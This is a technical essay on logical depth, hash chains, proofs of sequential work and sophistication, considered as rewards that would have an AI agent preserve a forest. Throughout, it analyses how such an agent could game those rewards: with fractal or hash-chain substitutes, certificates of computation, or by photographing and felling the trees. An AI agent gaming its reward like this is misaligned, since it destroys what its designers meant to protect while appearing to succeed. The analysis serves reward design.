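If a program of L bits prints x in t steps, x cannot be deeper than t at any significance of L bits or more. No program is compressible by its whole length, so a program of L bits always counts as a plausible history once the significance reaches L. In the notation used earlier, with p for the program and s for the significance:

|p| − K(p) < |p| = L ≤ s, and therefore Dₛ(x) ≤ t

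The statistical definition gives the same limit. Random bits produce this program with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so fast programs contribute at least 2⁻ᴸ to x's algorithmic probability. Because that probability is at most 1, fast programs account for at least a 2⁻ᴸ fraction of it, and the confidence that x took longer than t steps cannot exceed L bits.

The Sierpinski picture therefore has a depth of at most 10.5 million steps at any significance level of 504 bits or more. A working generator and a count of its steps are enough to establish this bound, without finding the shortest program. At lower significance levels, the generator alone doesn't establish the bound, because it might be compressible by more bits than the chosen level allows, and no general method can rule that out.

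A designer therefore has a reason to set the significance level well above the length of any generator the agent is likely to use, say at 10,000 bits. The natural structure then also counts as deep only if every fast program for it is compressible by at least 10,000 bits. A multi-million-bit image of a forest has room for that much redundancy, but a small object may not.

### The Mandelbrot set and its close-ups

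Drawing the Mandelbrot set takes more work per pixel. The usual program treats each pixel as a value of c and repeatedly replaces z with z² + c until z is more than 2 from the origin or the count reaches a limit. With a million pixels and a limit of 1,000, the program performs at most a billion repetitions. If each repetition takes ten steps, the total is at most 10 billion steps, or 10,000 per pixel. A laptop finishes in under a minute, and the program fits in a few thousand bits, so the picture is shallow by any depth threshold a designer would set to protect a forest.

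Close-ups of fractals need a more careful argument because the programs that draw them can be long. *Complexity measures for complex systems and complex objects* disputes a back-cover note that put the information content of a book's cover fractal at essentially zero. The program for that image must also specify the corners of the view, which someone had chosen to frame an interesting image. Since coordinates can have any number of unpredictable digits, close-ups of the Mandelbrot set can have any desired Kolmogorov complexity. An agent rewarded for Kolmogorov complexity could exploit this by adding digits to the coordinates, but the extra digits do not by themselves make an image deep.

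To see why, suppose a program consists of L bits of instructions followed by m random bits of data. As with the coin tosses in the slow growth law, the data are almost never compressible by more than a few bits, k. They therefore add almost as much to K(p) as to |p|, and with c for a small constant,

|p| − K(p) ≤ L + k + c

The number m cancels out, so a program with a million random digits qualifies as a plausible fast history at almost the same significance level as one with ten.

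Extreme close-ups of a fractal take longer to compute because the arithmetic needs about as many digits as the coordinates. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by the school method takes a million small multiplications. Images near the boundary also often need a higher limit on repetitions. Programmers avoid much of this work by computing one point at full precision and treating its neighbours as small deviations from it. The time needed to compute every point at full precision is therefore only an upper limit on the image's depth.

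### Fractal forgeries

In the 1980s, Richard Voss, a physicist at IBM, made computer images of mountains and planets that he called fractal forgeries. They are more tempting substitutes than geometric fractals because they look like natural terrain and their random detail can give them high Kolmogorov complexity.

One standard program for making such terrain starts with random heights at the four corners of a square. It adds points halfway between existing ones and sets each new height to the average of its neighbours' heights, plus or minus a random amount. It then repeats the process on the smaller squares with smaller random amounts. Ten rounds give a grid of 1,025 by 1,025 points. If each height uses 16 random bits, the landscape contains about 16.8 million random bits, and a program that reproduces it can almost never be much shorter than that.

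The landscape is still shallow. Even at 100 steps per height, the program needs about 105 million steps, or roughly six for each random bit. Its instructions take perhaps a few thousand bits, and the random data barely affect the significance level at which the program qualifies, for the same reason as with close-ups. Bennett (2018), in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, gives a simpler example, a sequence that alternates zeros with random bits. It is shallow because a computer can quickly produce it from its random part.

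The agent could also replace the random bits with the output of a fast pseudorandom generator and a 64-bit seed. The Kolmogorov complexity of the landscape would fall from millions of bits to a few thousand, but the panel would look the same to a viewer. The depth would be low with either source of bits.

A plant can easily be confused with its fractal imitation. *Quantum information science and complex quantum systems* describes a fern as logically deep because it has a simple explanation that takes a long time to run. That is plausible for a living fern, with its cells, genome and evolutionary past, but wrong for mathematician Michael Barnsley's fractal fern, which needs only four rules with six numbers each and which a computer can draw almost immediately. A black outline of a real fern could be nearly as shallow as Barnsley's, because it leaves out most of what took so long to develop.

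### Fractals that grow one particle at a time

Some random fractals take much longer to generate than others if running time is measured as parallel time. Machta and Greenlaw's *The Computational Complexity of Generating Random Fractals* compares two that are easy to describe. Mandelbrot percolation divides a square into smaller squares, deletes some at random, and repeats the process inside those that remain. Diffusion-limited aggregation starts with one fixed particle and releases others from far away, one at a time. Each wanders at random until it touches the cluster and sticks, and the cluster grows into a branching shape like frost or coral.

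A parallel computer can simulate Mandelbrot percolation in constant time, because it can check all the random deletions at once. In diffusion-limited aggregation, a particle's path may end on a branch that an earlier particle formed, so the order of arrival matters. Machta and Greenlaw prove that simulating this process is P-complete. A very fast parallel method for it would therefore give one for every problem that a serial computer can solve in polynomial time, so such a method is unlikely to exist.

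*Structural and computational depth of diffusion limited aggregation* notes that the proof still allows parallel time to grow more slowly than the number of particles, and presents an algorithm that builds the cluster in repeated rounds. If each particle is linked to the one it stuck to, the cluster forms a tree, and Machta reports that the algorithm adds nearly one level of this tree per parallel step. Under slightly different rules, where particles start in the middle of the cluster and stick as soon as they step outside it, a parallel computer can generate the resulting cluster very quickly.

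An agent scored on parallel depth would therefore score higher with a frost-like cluster than with a Sierpinski triangle. The number of serial steps still grows only as a modest power of the number of particles, so the agent can get the higher score without much computing.

### Full pictures and late rows

An easier way to raise the score with a cellular automaton is to show only a late row of its run. A picture of every row from a simple start is shallow for its size on a serial computer, however complicated the rule, because the program performs one update for each cell it prints. A single late row has far fewer cells but may need all the updates that came before it.

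A program can compute a row of Rule 90 without simulating the rows before it. With rows numbered from 0, a cell in row n that is reached from the starting cell by k moves right and n − k moves left is black exactly when k and n − k, written in binary, have no 1 in the same place. In row 5, for example, the cell with k = 1 is black because 001 and 100 do not overlap, while the cell with k = 2 is white because 010 and 011 do. Filling in row 1,000,000 this way takes about a million such tests, whereas simulating all the rows takes about a trillion updates.

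No such formula was known for some other rules when Zwirn and Delahaye wrote. They found no obvious way to compute a late row of Rule 30 or Rule 110 without computing the earlier rows. Wolfram called this property computational irreducibility, meaning that the only way to learn the state after n steps is, in effect, to run all n. He conjectured that most systems have it.

Grassberger (2012), in *Randomness, Information, and Complexity*, gives an example that is probably deep for its size. Rule 86, the mirror image of Rule 30, grows a pattern downward from a single black cell. In very long simulations, the column directly below that cell looks like coin tosses, although a tiny program determines all of it. Computing N cells of the column takes about N² operations, and researchers believed that direct simulation was the only way to get them. A million cells take about a trillion updates, or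 a million per cell displayed, whereas the full picture of the same run takes only one update per cell.

So a thin strip can be much deeper for its size than the picture that contains it. Bennett compares such cases to a microscopic fossil, which can be evidence of an arbitrarily long evolution. An agent given a structure-preservation reward can therefore discard most of a long computation and display only the part with the highest score. Grassberger did something similar, for a different reason, in an illustration of Rule 110. It shows only every 21st row and condenses 14 cells into each pixel, so each pixel accounts for 294 cell updates.

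### What irreducibility leaves unproved

Even a proof that a rule is irreducible would not show that any particular row is deep. Zwirn and Delahaye considered defining irreducibility by logical depth, with the depth of row n growing at least as fast as n², but decided against it. Irreducibility concerns a single program that must work for every n, while depth allows a different program for each row. For example, a system might need ever longer computations to produce each successive yes-or-no answer, but each answer is a single bit, which a short program can print immediately.

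No one has proved that the Rule 86 column is deep, and the same is true of the digits of pi. The column could turn out to be shallow if someone found a formula for it like the one for Rule 90.

Universality is a better reason to expect deep rows, though only from suitable starting patterns. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation. Its rows settle into a background that repeats every 14 cells, and the boundaries between shifted pieces of this background move and collide like particles. A starting row can therefore encode a program, and a late row can contain its result. If the program is short, runs for a long time and has no shortcut, that late row may be deep.

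A universal rule can still produce shallow patterns. In the Game of Life, a live cell on a square grid survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The game can be set up to calculate the digits of pi, but Grassberger reports that most random starts become more intricate for only about 400 steps. Small moving patterns then collide with more interesting structures and destroy them, and after about 2,000 steps only dull remnants are left. An agent that filled its panels this way would get a shallow picture, because a few thousand updates per cell are enough to produce it.

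*Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) uses the Game of Life to argue against depth, because a short, fast program can behave in very complicated ways without running for long. This is a fair objection to depth as a general measure of complexity. But a reward for preserving structure should give intricate patterns a low score if they are quick to compute, provided the forest it is meant to protect is not equally quick to compute.

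### How depth rises and then vanishes

Bennett's example of self-organisation is a row of cells with a rule that can run backwards. A cell takes the opposite of its previous colour if exactly two of its four nearest neighbours, two on each side, are black now. Otherwise it returns to its previous colour. The row starts as a repeating pattern with one small irregularity, which spreads and leaves an increasingly complex pattern behind it.

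Suppose the row is a closed ring of 1,000 cells, and the instructions and starting pattern take 1,000 bits. The rule depends on the present and previous rows, so a complete state takes 2,000 bits. A program can reproduce the state reached after a trillion steps by running the rule, with 40 bits to specify the number of steps. This program is 1,040 bits long, compared with 2,000 for one that prints the state directly. If there is no shortcut, the state is about a quadrillion cell updates deep, with up to 960 bits of significance.

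If the rule runs for a random number of steps that takes 1,900 bits to write down, the program that simulates the true history needs 2,900 bits, which is longer than the print program. The long history is then no longer the best explanation of the state, even though it happened. By then a typical row looks random, with only short-range correlations, and is shallow. Bennett finds this decline when the running time is comparable to the time the system takes to return near its starting state, a time that grows exponentially with the number of cells.

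The decline occurs only if the number of steps takes many bits to describe. A few symbols describe 2¹⁹⁰⁰, so the state after exactly that many steps could still be deep. No agent could carry out either run. In any run an agent could carry out, the step count takes few bits to describe and this kind of decline never begins, so the agent has a reason to keep the automaton running.

Natural objects can also have a long past without much depth. Bennett mentions old rocks, whose isotopes record how long ago they solidified. These rocks are shallow if a computer can quickly simulate their ageing. The Sun's ratio of hydrogen to helium is also evidence of its age, but *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* argues that the Sun's turbulence probably erases details such as the positions of past sunspots fairly quickly.

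### Which patterns a reward for depth would penalize

The serial costs worked out above, at five steps per automaton cell, range from a few steps per displayed bit to several million:

| Pattern | Steps per displayed bit | What could change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Sierpinski triangle, 1,024 rows | At most about 5 | A significance level below the program's length |
| Fractal landscape | About 6 | Slower rendering |
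| Mandelbrot set, limit of 1,000 repetitions | At most about 10,000 | A higher limit or an extreme close-up |
| Rule 86, every row shown | At most about 5 | Leaving rows out |
| Rule 86, central column of a million cells | About 5 million | A shortcut, which would lower it |

A reward that required a billion steps per bit would be zero for all of them. For the first four patterns, known programs establish this without any unproved conjecture. The conclusion assumes a simple reference computer and a significance level greater than the length of the generator's instructions, with a small margin for random data.

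The central column misses the threshold only because the run was short. The computation per bit grows in proportion to the column's length, and a program that packs 64 cells into each machine word can compute a million cells in minutes. A column of a billion cells would take a million times as much work and would pass the threshold if there is no shortcut. An agent could reach the same score on a smaller panel with a slow generator, a short program made to run for a long time before it prints anything.

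## How an agent could make deep substitutes: slow programs and copied material

Under the slow growth law, an agent can still make a deep substitute. It can spend the computing time needed to run a slow generator, or avoid nearly all of that computation by copying something that is already deep.

### A landscape from a hash chain

A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that changing a single bit changes about half of the output. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns an input of any length into 256 bits. A hash chain is the result of applying such a function to its own output many times in a row. This Python program starts with 256 zeros and scrambles them a quadrillion times:

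```
import hashlib
s=bytes(32)
for i in range(10**15):s=hashlib.sha256(s).digest()
```

Nobody knows how to get the last value without computing the earlier ones. At ten million hashes a second, the program finishes in about three years. A processor that draws 100 watts would use about 2,800 kilowatt-hours in that time.

May (1994), in *Logical Depth*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, explains that the scrambled output has no more entropy than the input, because the input determines it completely. The output does have more logical depth, because anyone retracing it probably has to repeat the computation, though somebody may know a trick for skipping the work.

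The fractal landscapes described earlier are shallow when their seeds are ordinary. If the agent instead uses the last value of the hash chain as the seed, the same drawing program produces terrain that looks no different to a viewer but may be about as deep as the chain is long.

To see why, let T be the number of steps in the chain, m the number of bits in the seed, c the length of the instructions for the chain and g the length of the instructions for drawing. A program that runs the chain and then draws the landscape x contains both sets of instructions and the number T, which takes about log T bits. Random typing produces this program with probability 2^−(log T + c + g), so the landscape's algorithmic probability P(x) is at least that large.

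Now assume that the chain has no shortcut. Programs that finish in fewer than about T steps then have no better chance of producing x than the chance of typing the drawing instructions followed by the right seed, which is 2^−(m + g). Dividing one probability by the other gives

Pₜ(x) / P(x) ≤ 2^−(m + g) / 2^−(log T + c + g) = 2^−(m − log T − c), with t ≈ T

The landscape is therefore about T-deep with roughly m − log T − c bits of confidence, and Bennett's other definition gives nearly the same number of bits. Under that definition, the fast alternative is a program that stores the seed, which is a poor explanation because the m stored bits can be compressed to the log T + c bits that compute them.

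This result resembles the one for Bennett's diagonal construction, but an ordinary computer can run a hash chain. The chain also needs little memory. According to *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, if strong pseudorandom functions exist, the memory needed to make deep objects has to grow only as a power of the logarithm of their depth. The depth of the output depends on the chain having no shortcut, which nobody has proved for any practical hash chain. If someone found a shortcut, every landscape made from that chain would turn out to have been shallow.

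### The seed limits the significance

The landscape's significance cannot be much more than m, however large the landscape is, because a fast program can always store the seed. For the SHA-256 program above, m is 256 and log T is about 50, which leaves 206 bits before subtracting c. On a simple computer the instructions for SHA-256 take a few thousand bits, so subtracting c leaves nothing. Storing the seed takes fewer bits than storing the instructions for computing it, so the landscape contains no usable evidence of the three-year run.

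The agent can fix this with a wider chain. Suppose each state consists of 80 blocks of 256 bits, or 20,480 bits in all, and each new block is the hash of the entire previous state together with the block's number. An update now takes about 3,300 times as much work, so three years of computing pay for about 300 billion updates. If the instructions take 5,000 bits, the significance is

20,480 − 38 − 5,000 ≈ 15,400 bits

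This exceeds the 10,000 bits that seemed safe against ordinary fractals. The design must never reduce the whole state to a single 256-bit value, because a fast program could store that value and continue from there.

If a designer raises the required significance again, the agent can widen the chain to match. A panel with a million bits of detail can hold a seed of several hundred thousand bits. The designer may reach a limit before the agent does, because the forest has to meet the same requirement.

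An agent can also generate the whole valley from one long computation. The 20,480-bit seed fits in 2.5 kilobytes, and adding a panel number to it gives every panel different terrain. The depth of all the panels together stays near T, but a reward that scored each panel separately would credit T steps for every panel. The same choice between scoring the whole and scoring each part arises in *Universal Ethics*, where Vidal and Delahaye propose an ethics that aims to preserve and increase logical depth. Two identical books in a library count about once if the library gets a single score, and twice if each book gets its own. Panels with a common seed are counted the same way, even though no two look alike.

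Busy beaver logical depth, a variant of logical depth, would give slow generators almost no credit. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* defines it by replacing a program's running time with the smallest number j such that some program of at most j bits runs at least as long before halting. Very short programs can run longer than any physical process, so a quadrillion steps add only a few bits to the score, apart from a constant. The same is true of any step count someone might assign to a forest's history, so the variant would make the hash chain worthless to the agent but would also leave the forest with almost no protection.

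### The price of matching evolution

May describes the depth of life as the billions of years and enormous numbers of generations it took to find the few DNA sequences that work. Whether an agent can match this depth depends on what counts as one step. A processor that performs three billion steps a second completes about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ steps in a year. The table compares this with four billion years of life, counting steps in three ways.

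| Assumed cost of life's history | Steps in four billion years | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| One step per daily generation | 1.5 × 10¹² | 8 minutes |
| A million steps per daily generation | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 15 years |
| One step per picosecond, for chemical events | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 1.3 trillion years |

The three-year hash chain takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ machine steps. That is 200,000 times the first figure and a fifth of the second, but far less than the third. Adding processors would not help, because each link depends on the one before it. *Causal Depth as an Invariant of Irreducible Computation* (2026) similarly argues that energy can speed up each step but cannot reduce the number of steps in a chain of dependencies.

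All three figures are at most upper bounds on nature's depth, and only if a computer could reproduce the result with that much computation. Bennett explains that if a computer can simulate a system in t steps, the outcome is unlikely to be much deeper than t. As with the digits of pi, a lower bound is much harder to prove.

Nature may also have taken longer than necessary to produce an object. Depth depends on the fastest plausible way to produce it, while elapsed time measures how long its actual history took, and *Causal Depth as an Invariant of Irreducible Computation* points out that no known result makes the two approximately equal. It also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found simplified, large-scale descriptions of cellular automata, even the universal Rule 110, that ignore fine detail but remain exact. If the visible form of a forest is predictable in this way, a program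 that draws it need not follow every molecular collision, and the picosecond count greatly overstates the forest's depth.

The choice of computer can push the estimate the other way. In the first row, a whole generation, with all its chemistry, counts as one operation, which no simple computer can perform. A serial machine would also have to simulate organisms one after another, so the number of steps would grow with the number of organisms alive at the same time. A quantum computer might need far fewer steps than an ordinary one, since depth measured on the two machines agrees in general only if ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can.

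In a 2012 essay, Bennett imagines replacing every accident in Earth's history with a pseudorandom choice. The resulting organisms would have very little Kolmogorov complexity but about the same depth as real ones. The agent therefore needs to match only the number of steps behind a forest, not the information in it. A designer could stop every slow generator that anyone could run on present hardware by requiring 10²⁹ steps, but nobody has shown that a forest would meet that requirement.

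### Whether Bitcoin mining produces depth

People already use a great deal of computing power to calculate hashes. Bitcoin's blockchain is a shared record of transactions, divided into blocks. A new block is valid only if its hash falls below a target, so the computers that add blocks, known as miners, try different numbers in the block's header until one works. Zenil (2018), in *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, objects that an ethics of increasing logical depth would count mining as good. He argues that mining increases the depth of the world "without any evident benefit" and uses up natural resources. Replacing SHA-256 with a function that nobody could crack would not answer the objection, because mining would still be hard to justify.

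Vidal and Delahaye see the same record more favorably. They say the blockchain has great logical depth, which makes it nearly impossible to falsify in practice, and they offer it as a concrete link between depth and intrinsic value.

Both sides assume that mining produces depth, but whether it does depends on how one counts. Suppose the search for a block takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts. A program that stores the winning number can reproduce the block quickly. A program that searches for the number instead is about 80 bits shorter, so a single block has at most about 80 bits of significance, which is far too little to count as deep.

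A thousand blocks have up to 80,000 bits, ignoring the length of the search instructions. At a significance level of 10,000 bits, a program may store ten of the 80 bits for each block and search for the other 70, which takes about 1,000 × 2⁷⁰, or 10²⁴, attempts. So a long stretch of the blockchain is plausibly very deep on a serial computer, unless someone finds a faster way to search.

The record is much shallower when depth is measured in parallel time. Attempts at a block are independent, so a million machines finish about a million times sooner than one. Only the blocks themselves must be computed in order, because each must contain the hash of the previous one. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, or roughly 53,000 a year, and one processor running at ten million hashes a second can compute that many hashes in sequence in about five milliseconds. Mining with a realistic number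 of machines takes far more parallel time than this minimum, but the time falls as miners add hardware.

An agent scored on parallel depth would therefore do better by computing a single hash chain than by joining the miners. Under serial depth, the miners' combined effort counts, and Zenil's objection fully applies. Vidal and Delahaye's link between depth and value is weaker, because the computing is useful only insofar as people want those transactions protected. Miners could run the same search over blocks of random data, and the resulting record would be just as deep without protecting any transactions.

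### Certificates of elapsed computation

Cryptographers have separate tools for showing that a computation took a long time. Cryptocurrency mining, for example, uses proof of work. *Proofs of sequential work with unique proofs* (Zhang, 2019) describes the usual arrangement, in which a prover performs about N steps and a verifier checks the claim with far less computation, typically growing only as the logarithm of N. The prover can often split the work among many machines, so such a proof may be weak evidence of how much time passed.

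Solving a time-lock puzzle requires doing steps one after another. Gwern's *Time-lock encryption* surveys ways to encrypt data so that anyone can open it after enough serial computation, without a trusted third party holding the key. One method uses chained hashes. Another starts with a number such as 2 and squares it T times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by N, the product of two large secret primes. Supranational, a company that proposed a chip for checking such computations, reports that a puzzle of this general kind by the cryptographer Ron Rivest went unsolved at MIT for twenty years. Special hardware then solved it in almost two months.

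The answer to a squaring puzzle is nevertheless shallow, because the secret primes allow a shortcut. Suppose N = 55 = 5 × 11 and T = 10. Ten squarings of 2 give 2¹⁰²⁴, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 55. Someone who knows the primes can first replace the exponent with its remainder when divided by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, which is 24. Dividing 2²⁴ by 55 also leaves 16. For large numbers, this replaces trillions of squarings with a few thousand.

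A program that stores the two primes is about as long as one that stores their product, so it counts as a plausible fast history. Someone without the primes may have to compute for months, but the definition of logical depth covers every short program, including those that store the primes. Hash chains have no known secret that provides a similar shortcut.

Checking the answer to Rivest's puzzle took about as long as finding it. Proofs of sequential work are faster to check than to produce. Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan (2011) constructed one from hash functions they assume to be inherently sequential. The verifier sends a fresh puzzle, and an honest prover needs N sequential hash evaluations to answer it. Any feasible method of cheating needs at least a fixed fraction of that number, also in sequence.

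In their construction, the prover works through a network of nodes, labeling each one with the hash of the labels on the nodes that lead into it. The prover then sends a short hash that commits to all the labels, and the verifier asks to see a random selection of them, along with the labels each was computed from. A prover who made up many labels will almost certainly fail this check, and one who made up only a few still had to compute a long sequence of hashes, because the network still contains a long path even when many of its nodes are removed.

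Verifiable delay functions also require a set amount of sequential computation, but each input has only one correct output, and anyone can check the output quickly. They suit public lotteries, for example, where nobody should learn the result early enough to influence it.

None of these certificates measures the worth of a computation's output. A proof of a three-year computation is equally valid whether the output protects a lottery or covers a clear-cut valley. If a designer who could not compute depth rewarded certificates instead, the substitute would also have an advantage over the forest, because the agent could attach a certificate to its panels and the forest has none.

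### Copies and collages

The agent can copy a deep object instead of running the long computation itself. If someone publishes the final value of a hash chain, anyone can copy it instantly, and the copy is as deep as the original. The agent can also copy natural material. In the valley, it can photograph the canopy, fell the trees and show the photograph on the panels. If the pixels are the same, every measure computed only from the pixels gives the same score.

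Copying an object takes the same effort however deep the object is. Raising the required depth from 10¹² steps to 10²⁹ would stop the slow generator, but if a forest met the higher requirement, a photograph of it would too.

Altered copies can keep their depth as well. Let x be the source, y the altered version, and R a short, fast program that recovers x from y. Then y must be nearly as deep as x, because otherwise R would quickly turn a shallow object into a deep one. Applying the slow growth inequality to R gives

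Dₛ(y) ≥ D₍ₛ₊|R|₊c₎(x) − (running time of R)

where c is again a small constant. Suppose the agent cuts a photograph into 100 rectangles and rearranges them. Six numbers of 12 bits each describe a rectangle's size, its place in the photograph and its place in the collage. Reversing the whole rearrangement takes about 7,200 bits plus a few instructions. At any given significance, the collage is therefore about as deep as the photograph is at a level roughly 7,200 bits higher. For a deep photograph with millions of redundant bits, this is a small loss.

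The argument fails if the alteration destroys the evidence, as reducing a fern to a black outline does. Random errors do less harm. According to Bennett's 2012 essay, sending a deep object through a noisy channel lowers its significance but leaves its depth about the same, as long as enough evidence survives.

Small by-products may be almost as deep as great works. After Bennett's talk about the pull-tab of a beer can, the physicist Joel Lebowitz asked how its complexity compared with that of the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada. Bennett answered that the Alhambra is deeper, "but maybe not much". He also argued that a deep object tends to make its surroundings deep, so the tab probably made the ground it lay on nearly as deep as the civilization that produced the beer. An agent could therefore clear the valley and keep much of its depth by leaving some litter behind.

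Designers could compare new objects with a record of existing ones to expose copies, but a fresh hash chain would still look new.

### Images from a trained model

A generative model is a neural network trained on many examples to produce new ones like them. Jukic suggests that neural networks inherit the logical depth of their training data and gain more from the computing spent on training, but calls this a loose mental model, not a rigorous explanation. The slow growth law allows both, and also allows a short program to turn a deep network into a deep image in seconds. But the law sets only an upper limit on the output's depth, so a deep network can also produce a shallow image, such as a blank square.

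A single image is weak evidence of the training behind it. Suppose an image takes 8 million bits and the model has 10 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 160 billion bits. A program that contains the model is 20,000 times as long as one that just prints the image. A program that repeats the training would usually need the training photographs too, which may take even more bits. Both programs are too long to be plausible histories of one picture in Bennett's sense. An image can still be deep if it closely reproduces a deep photograph from the training data.

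A collection of a million such images, however, takes 8 trillion bits, 50 times as many as the model. A program that stores the model once, along with the prompt and random seed for each image, is much shorter than one that stores all the images directly, so the collection contains strong evidence that the model exists. Whether the collection is deep then depends largely on the model.

Training on photographs need not make a model's weights deep. A billion photographs of a million bits each take up 10¹⁵ bits, thousands of times more than the weights. Unless the photographs have a very short description, a program that contains them and trains on them is longer than the weights themselves. The model may inherit depth from the photographs, but its weights aren't evidence of a long training run.

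The case is stronger if the model is trained on data generated from simple rules. Jukic mentions training data from games such as Minecraft, which build a rich world from a small set of rules. If the rules, the training program and its random seed take a few million bits, they are a far shorter description of the weights, which take 160 billion bits. The only known way to get from that description to the weights is to run the training, so the weights are plausibly about as deep as the training run is long. The agent could then fill the valley with the model's images, generating each in seconds, just as one hash chain can supply every panel.

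## Sophistication: counting only the structured part of a description

An agent rewarded for logical depth can increase its reward by using electricity to run a computation for longer. Sophistication is the length in bits of the part of a shortest description that states regularities, leaving out random detail, so it ignores running time. The output of a short program has low sophistication however long the program runs. A hash chain would therefore get the agent almost no reward, but the forest also scores low for the same reason.

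### Two-part descriptions

In the 1970s Kolmogorov proposed describing a string x in two parts. The first is a model, a finite set S of strings that share the regularities of x. The second is the data that picks x out of S. If the members of S are listed in dictionary order, the data can be x's position in the list, which takes about log₂ |S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. The whole description takes K(S) + log₂ |S| bits, where K(S) is the length of the shortest program that prints every member of S and then stops.

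Take a string of a million coin tosses followed by a million zeros. The table compares three models for it.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every string of 2 million bits | A few hundred | 2,000,000 | About 2 million |
| Every such string whose second half is all zeros | A few hundred | 1,000,000 | About 1 million |
| The string itself and nothing else | About 1,000,000 | 0 | About 1 million |

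The set of all strings is a simple model but misses the zeros, so the total is twice as long as necessary. The set that contains only the string itself gives a short total but counts every coin toss as a regularity. Sophistication is the size of the smallest model whose total comes within c bits of the shortest possible description:

soph_c(x) = min { K(S) : x is in S and K(S) + log |S| ≤ K(x) + c }

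With a margin c of a few hundred bits, the smallest such model is the set of strings that end in a million zeros. The string's sophistication is therefore at most a few hundred bits, although its Kolmogorov complexity is about a million bits.

The program for S has to stop when its list is complete. Without that condition, the set of all strings whose Kolmogorov complexity is at most K(x) would fit any string x. A short program can list these strings by running all sufficiently short programs side by side, and the position of x in the list can be given in only about K(x) bits. But the listing program could never stop, because no general method can determine whether the programs still running will halt.

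Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, trace the name to Moshe Koppel, who worked with infinite sequences and used functions instead of sets as models. Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow later simplified Koppel's definition for finite strings. In their version, the model is a program p that halts on every input, and sophistication is the length of the shortest such p that outputs x on some input d with |p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + c. The two versions agree to within a multiple of log |x|, where |x| is the length of x, if the margin c is allowed to change by a similar amount.

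### Coarse sophistication and effective complexity

Sophistication can change abruptly with the margin c, much as logical depth can with the significance level. Antunes and colleagues prove that, for every large enough c, the sophistication of infinitely many strings falls by at least three-quarters of the string's length when c rises by a fixed multiple of log c.

Antunes and Fortnow's remedy, coarse sophistication, adds the margin to the score and takes the lowest total:

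csoph(x) = min over c of { c + soph_c(x) }

As Bédard (2020) points out in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, the fix undervalues the most sophisticated strings. Suppose a million-bit string has a Kolmogorov complexity of 900,000, and the only model that fits it with a margin below 100,000 is the string itself. Its sophistication at small margins is about 900,000. At a margin of 100,000, however, the set of all million-bit strings also fits, and this model takes almost no bits to describe, so the string's coarse sophistication is only about 100,000. The coarse sophistication of any n-bit string x cannot be much more than the smaller of K(x) and n − K(x), which is at most n/2.

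Effective complexity, the measure that Buckley and colleagues took as their starting point, uses probability distributions instead of sets. The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd introduced it, and Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, made the definition precise. The total information of a distribution E is K(E) + H(E), the length of its shortest description plus its entropy. A string x is typical of E if its probability is not much below 2^(−H(E)), the usual probability of a single outcome. The effective complexity of x is then

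min { K(E) : x is typical of E and K(E) + H(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ }

where Δ is a margin like c. For example, suppose someone tosses a coin a million times and it lands heads one time in ten. Each toss has about 0.469 bits of entropy, so a typical record has a Kolmogorov complexity of about 469,000 bits. A fair coin is a poor model because its entropy is a million bits. The biased coin fits, and its description needs only the number of tosses, the bias and a few instructions. The effective complexity is therefore at most a few hundred bits.

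Gell-Mann and Lloyd also let the user restrict the allowed distributions. Ay and colleagues give the example of a scientist who cares why the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, is close to 1/137. That scientist accepts only models in which values near 1/137 are expected, so the constant counts as a regularity instead of chance. A reward designer could similarly accept only models that account for the number of tree species in the valley. Ay and colleagues prove that such restrictions raise the score of an incompressible object that meets them by at most about the length of the restrictions' own description, if Δ grows to match. A designer who relies on restrictions must again write down what matters by hand, which Buckley and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

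### How the substitutes score

Sophistication cannot exceed K(x) by more than a constant, because the set containing only x is always an acceptable model. So any pattern with a short program scores low. Patterns with a lot of random detail score low too if a short program can list all the variations.

| Substitute | A model that fits it | Sophistication at most |
|---|---|---|
| Television static | Every image of the same size | A few hundred bits |
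| Sierpinski triangle, 1,024 rows | The picture itself | A few thousand bits |
| Fractal landscape with random heights | Every landscape the drawing program can produce | A few thousand bits |
| Landscape from a three-year hash chain | The picture itself | Several thousand bits |

Running the hash chain for 3,000 years instead of three would add only about ten bits, which are needed to write the larger step count. An agent that pays for its own electricity gets less for its money from the slow landscape than from static.

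Sophistication also has a counterpart to the slow growth law. *Algorithmic statistics* proves that a short program that halts on every input cannot turn an unsophisticated string into a highly sophisticated one, however long it runs. The result does not extend to programs that fail to halt on some inputs, such as a universal computer. A universal computer can produce a highly sophisticated string from that string's shortest program, which is unsophisticated because it is incompressible.

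A photograph of the forest still scores as high on sophistication as the forest itself, but the forest's score may not be high.

### Why the forest scores low too

If nature follows simple laws and the rest is chance, a short program can simulate the process that produced the forest, using coin tosses for the chance events. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, by Scott Aaronson, Sean Carroll and Lauren Ouellette, shows that the output of any such program almost certainly has low sophistication. The model can be the set of all outputs about as probable as the actual one. Describing this set takes only the program and a few more numbers, and the actual output is almost certainly a typical member.

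Suppose the laws of physics, the initial state of the universe and the instructions for choosing a view take roughly 10,000 bits. Writing the age of the universe in Planck times, the shortest unit physicists commonly use, takes about 203 more. A typical result of this process then has a sophistication of little more than 10,000 bits, even if the image itself takes millions. Every mutation, lightning strike and windblown seed belongs to the data, as do the accidents that decided which species live in the valley, although these may be what people most want to preserve.

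The conclusion holds even if the laws of nature are deterministic. The starting state, the laws and the elapsed time then fix the forest completely, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low, and therefore its sophistication is too.

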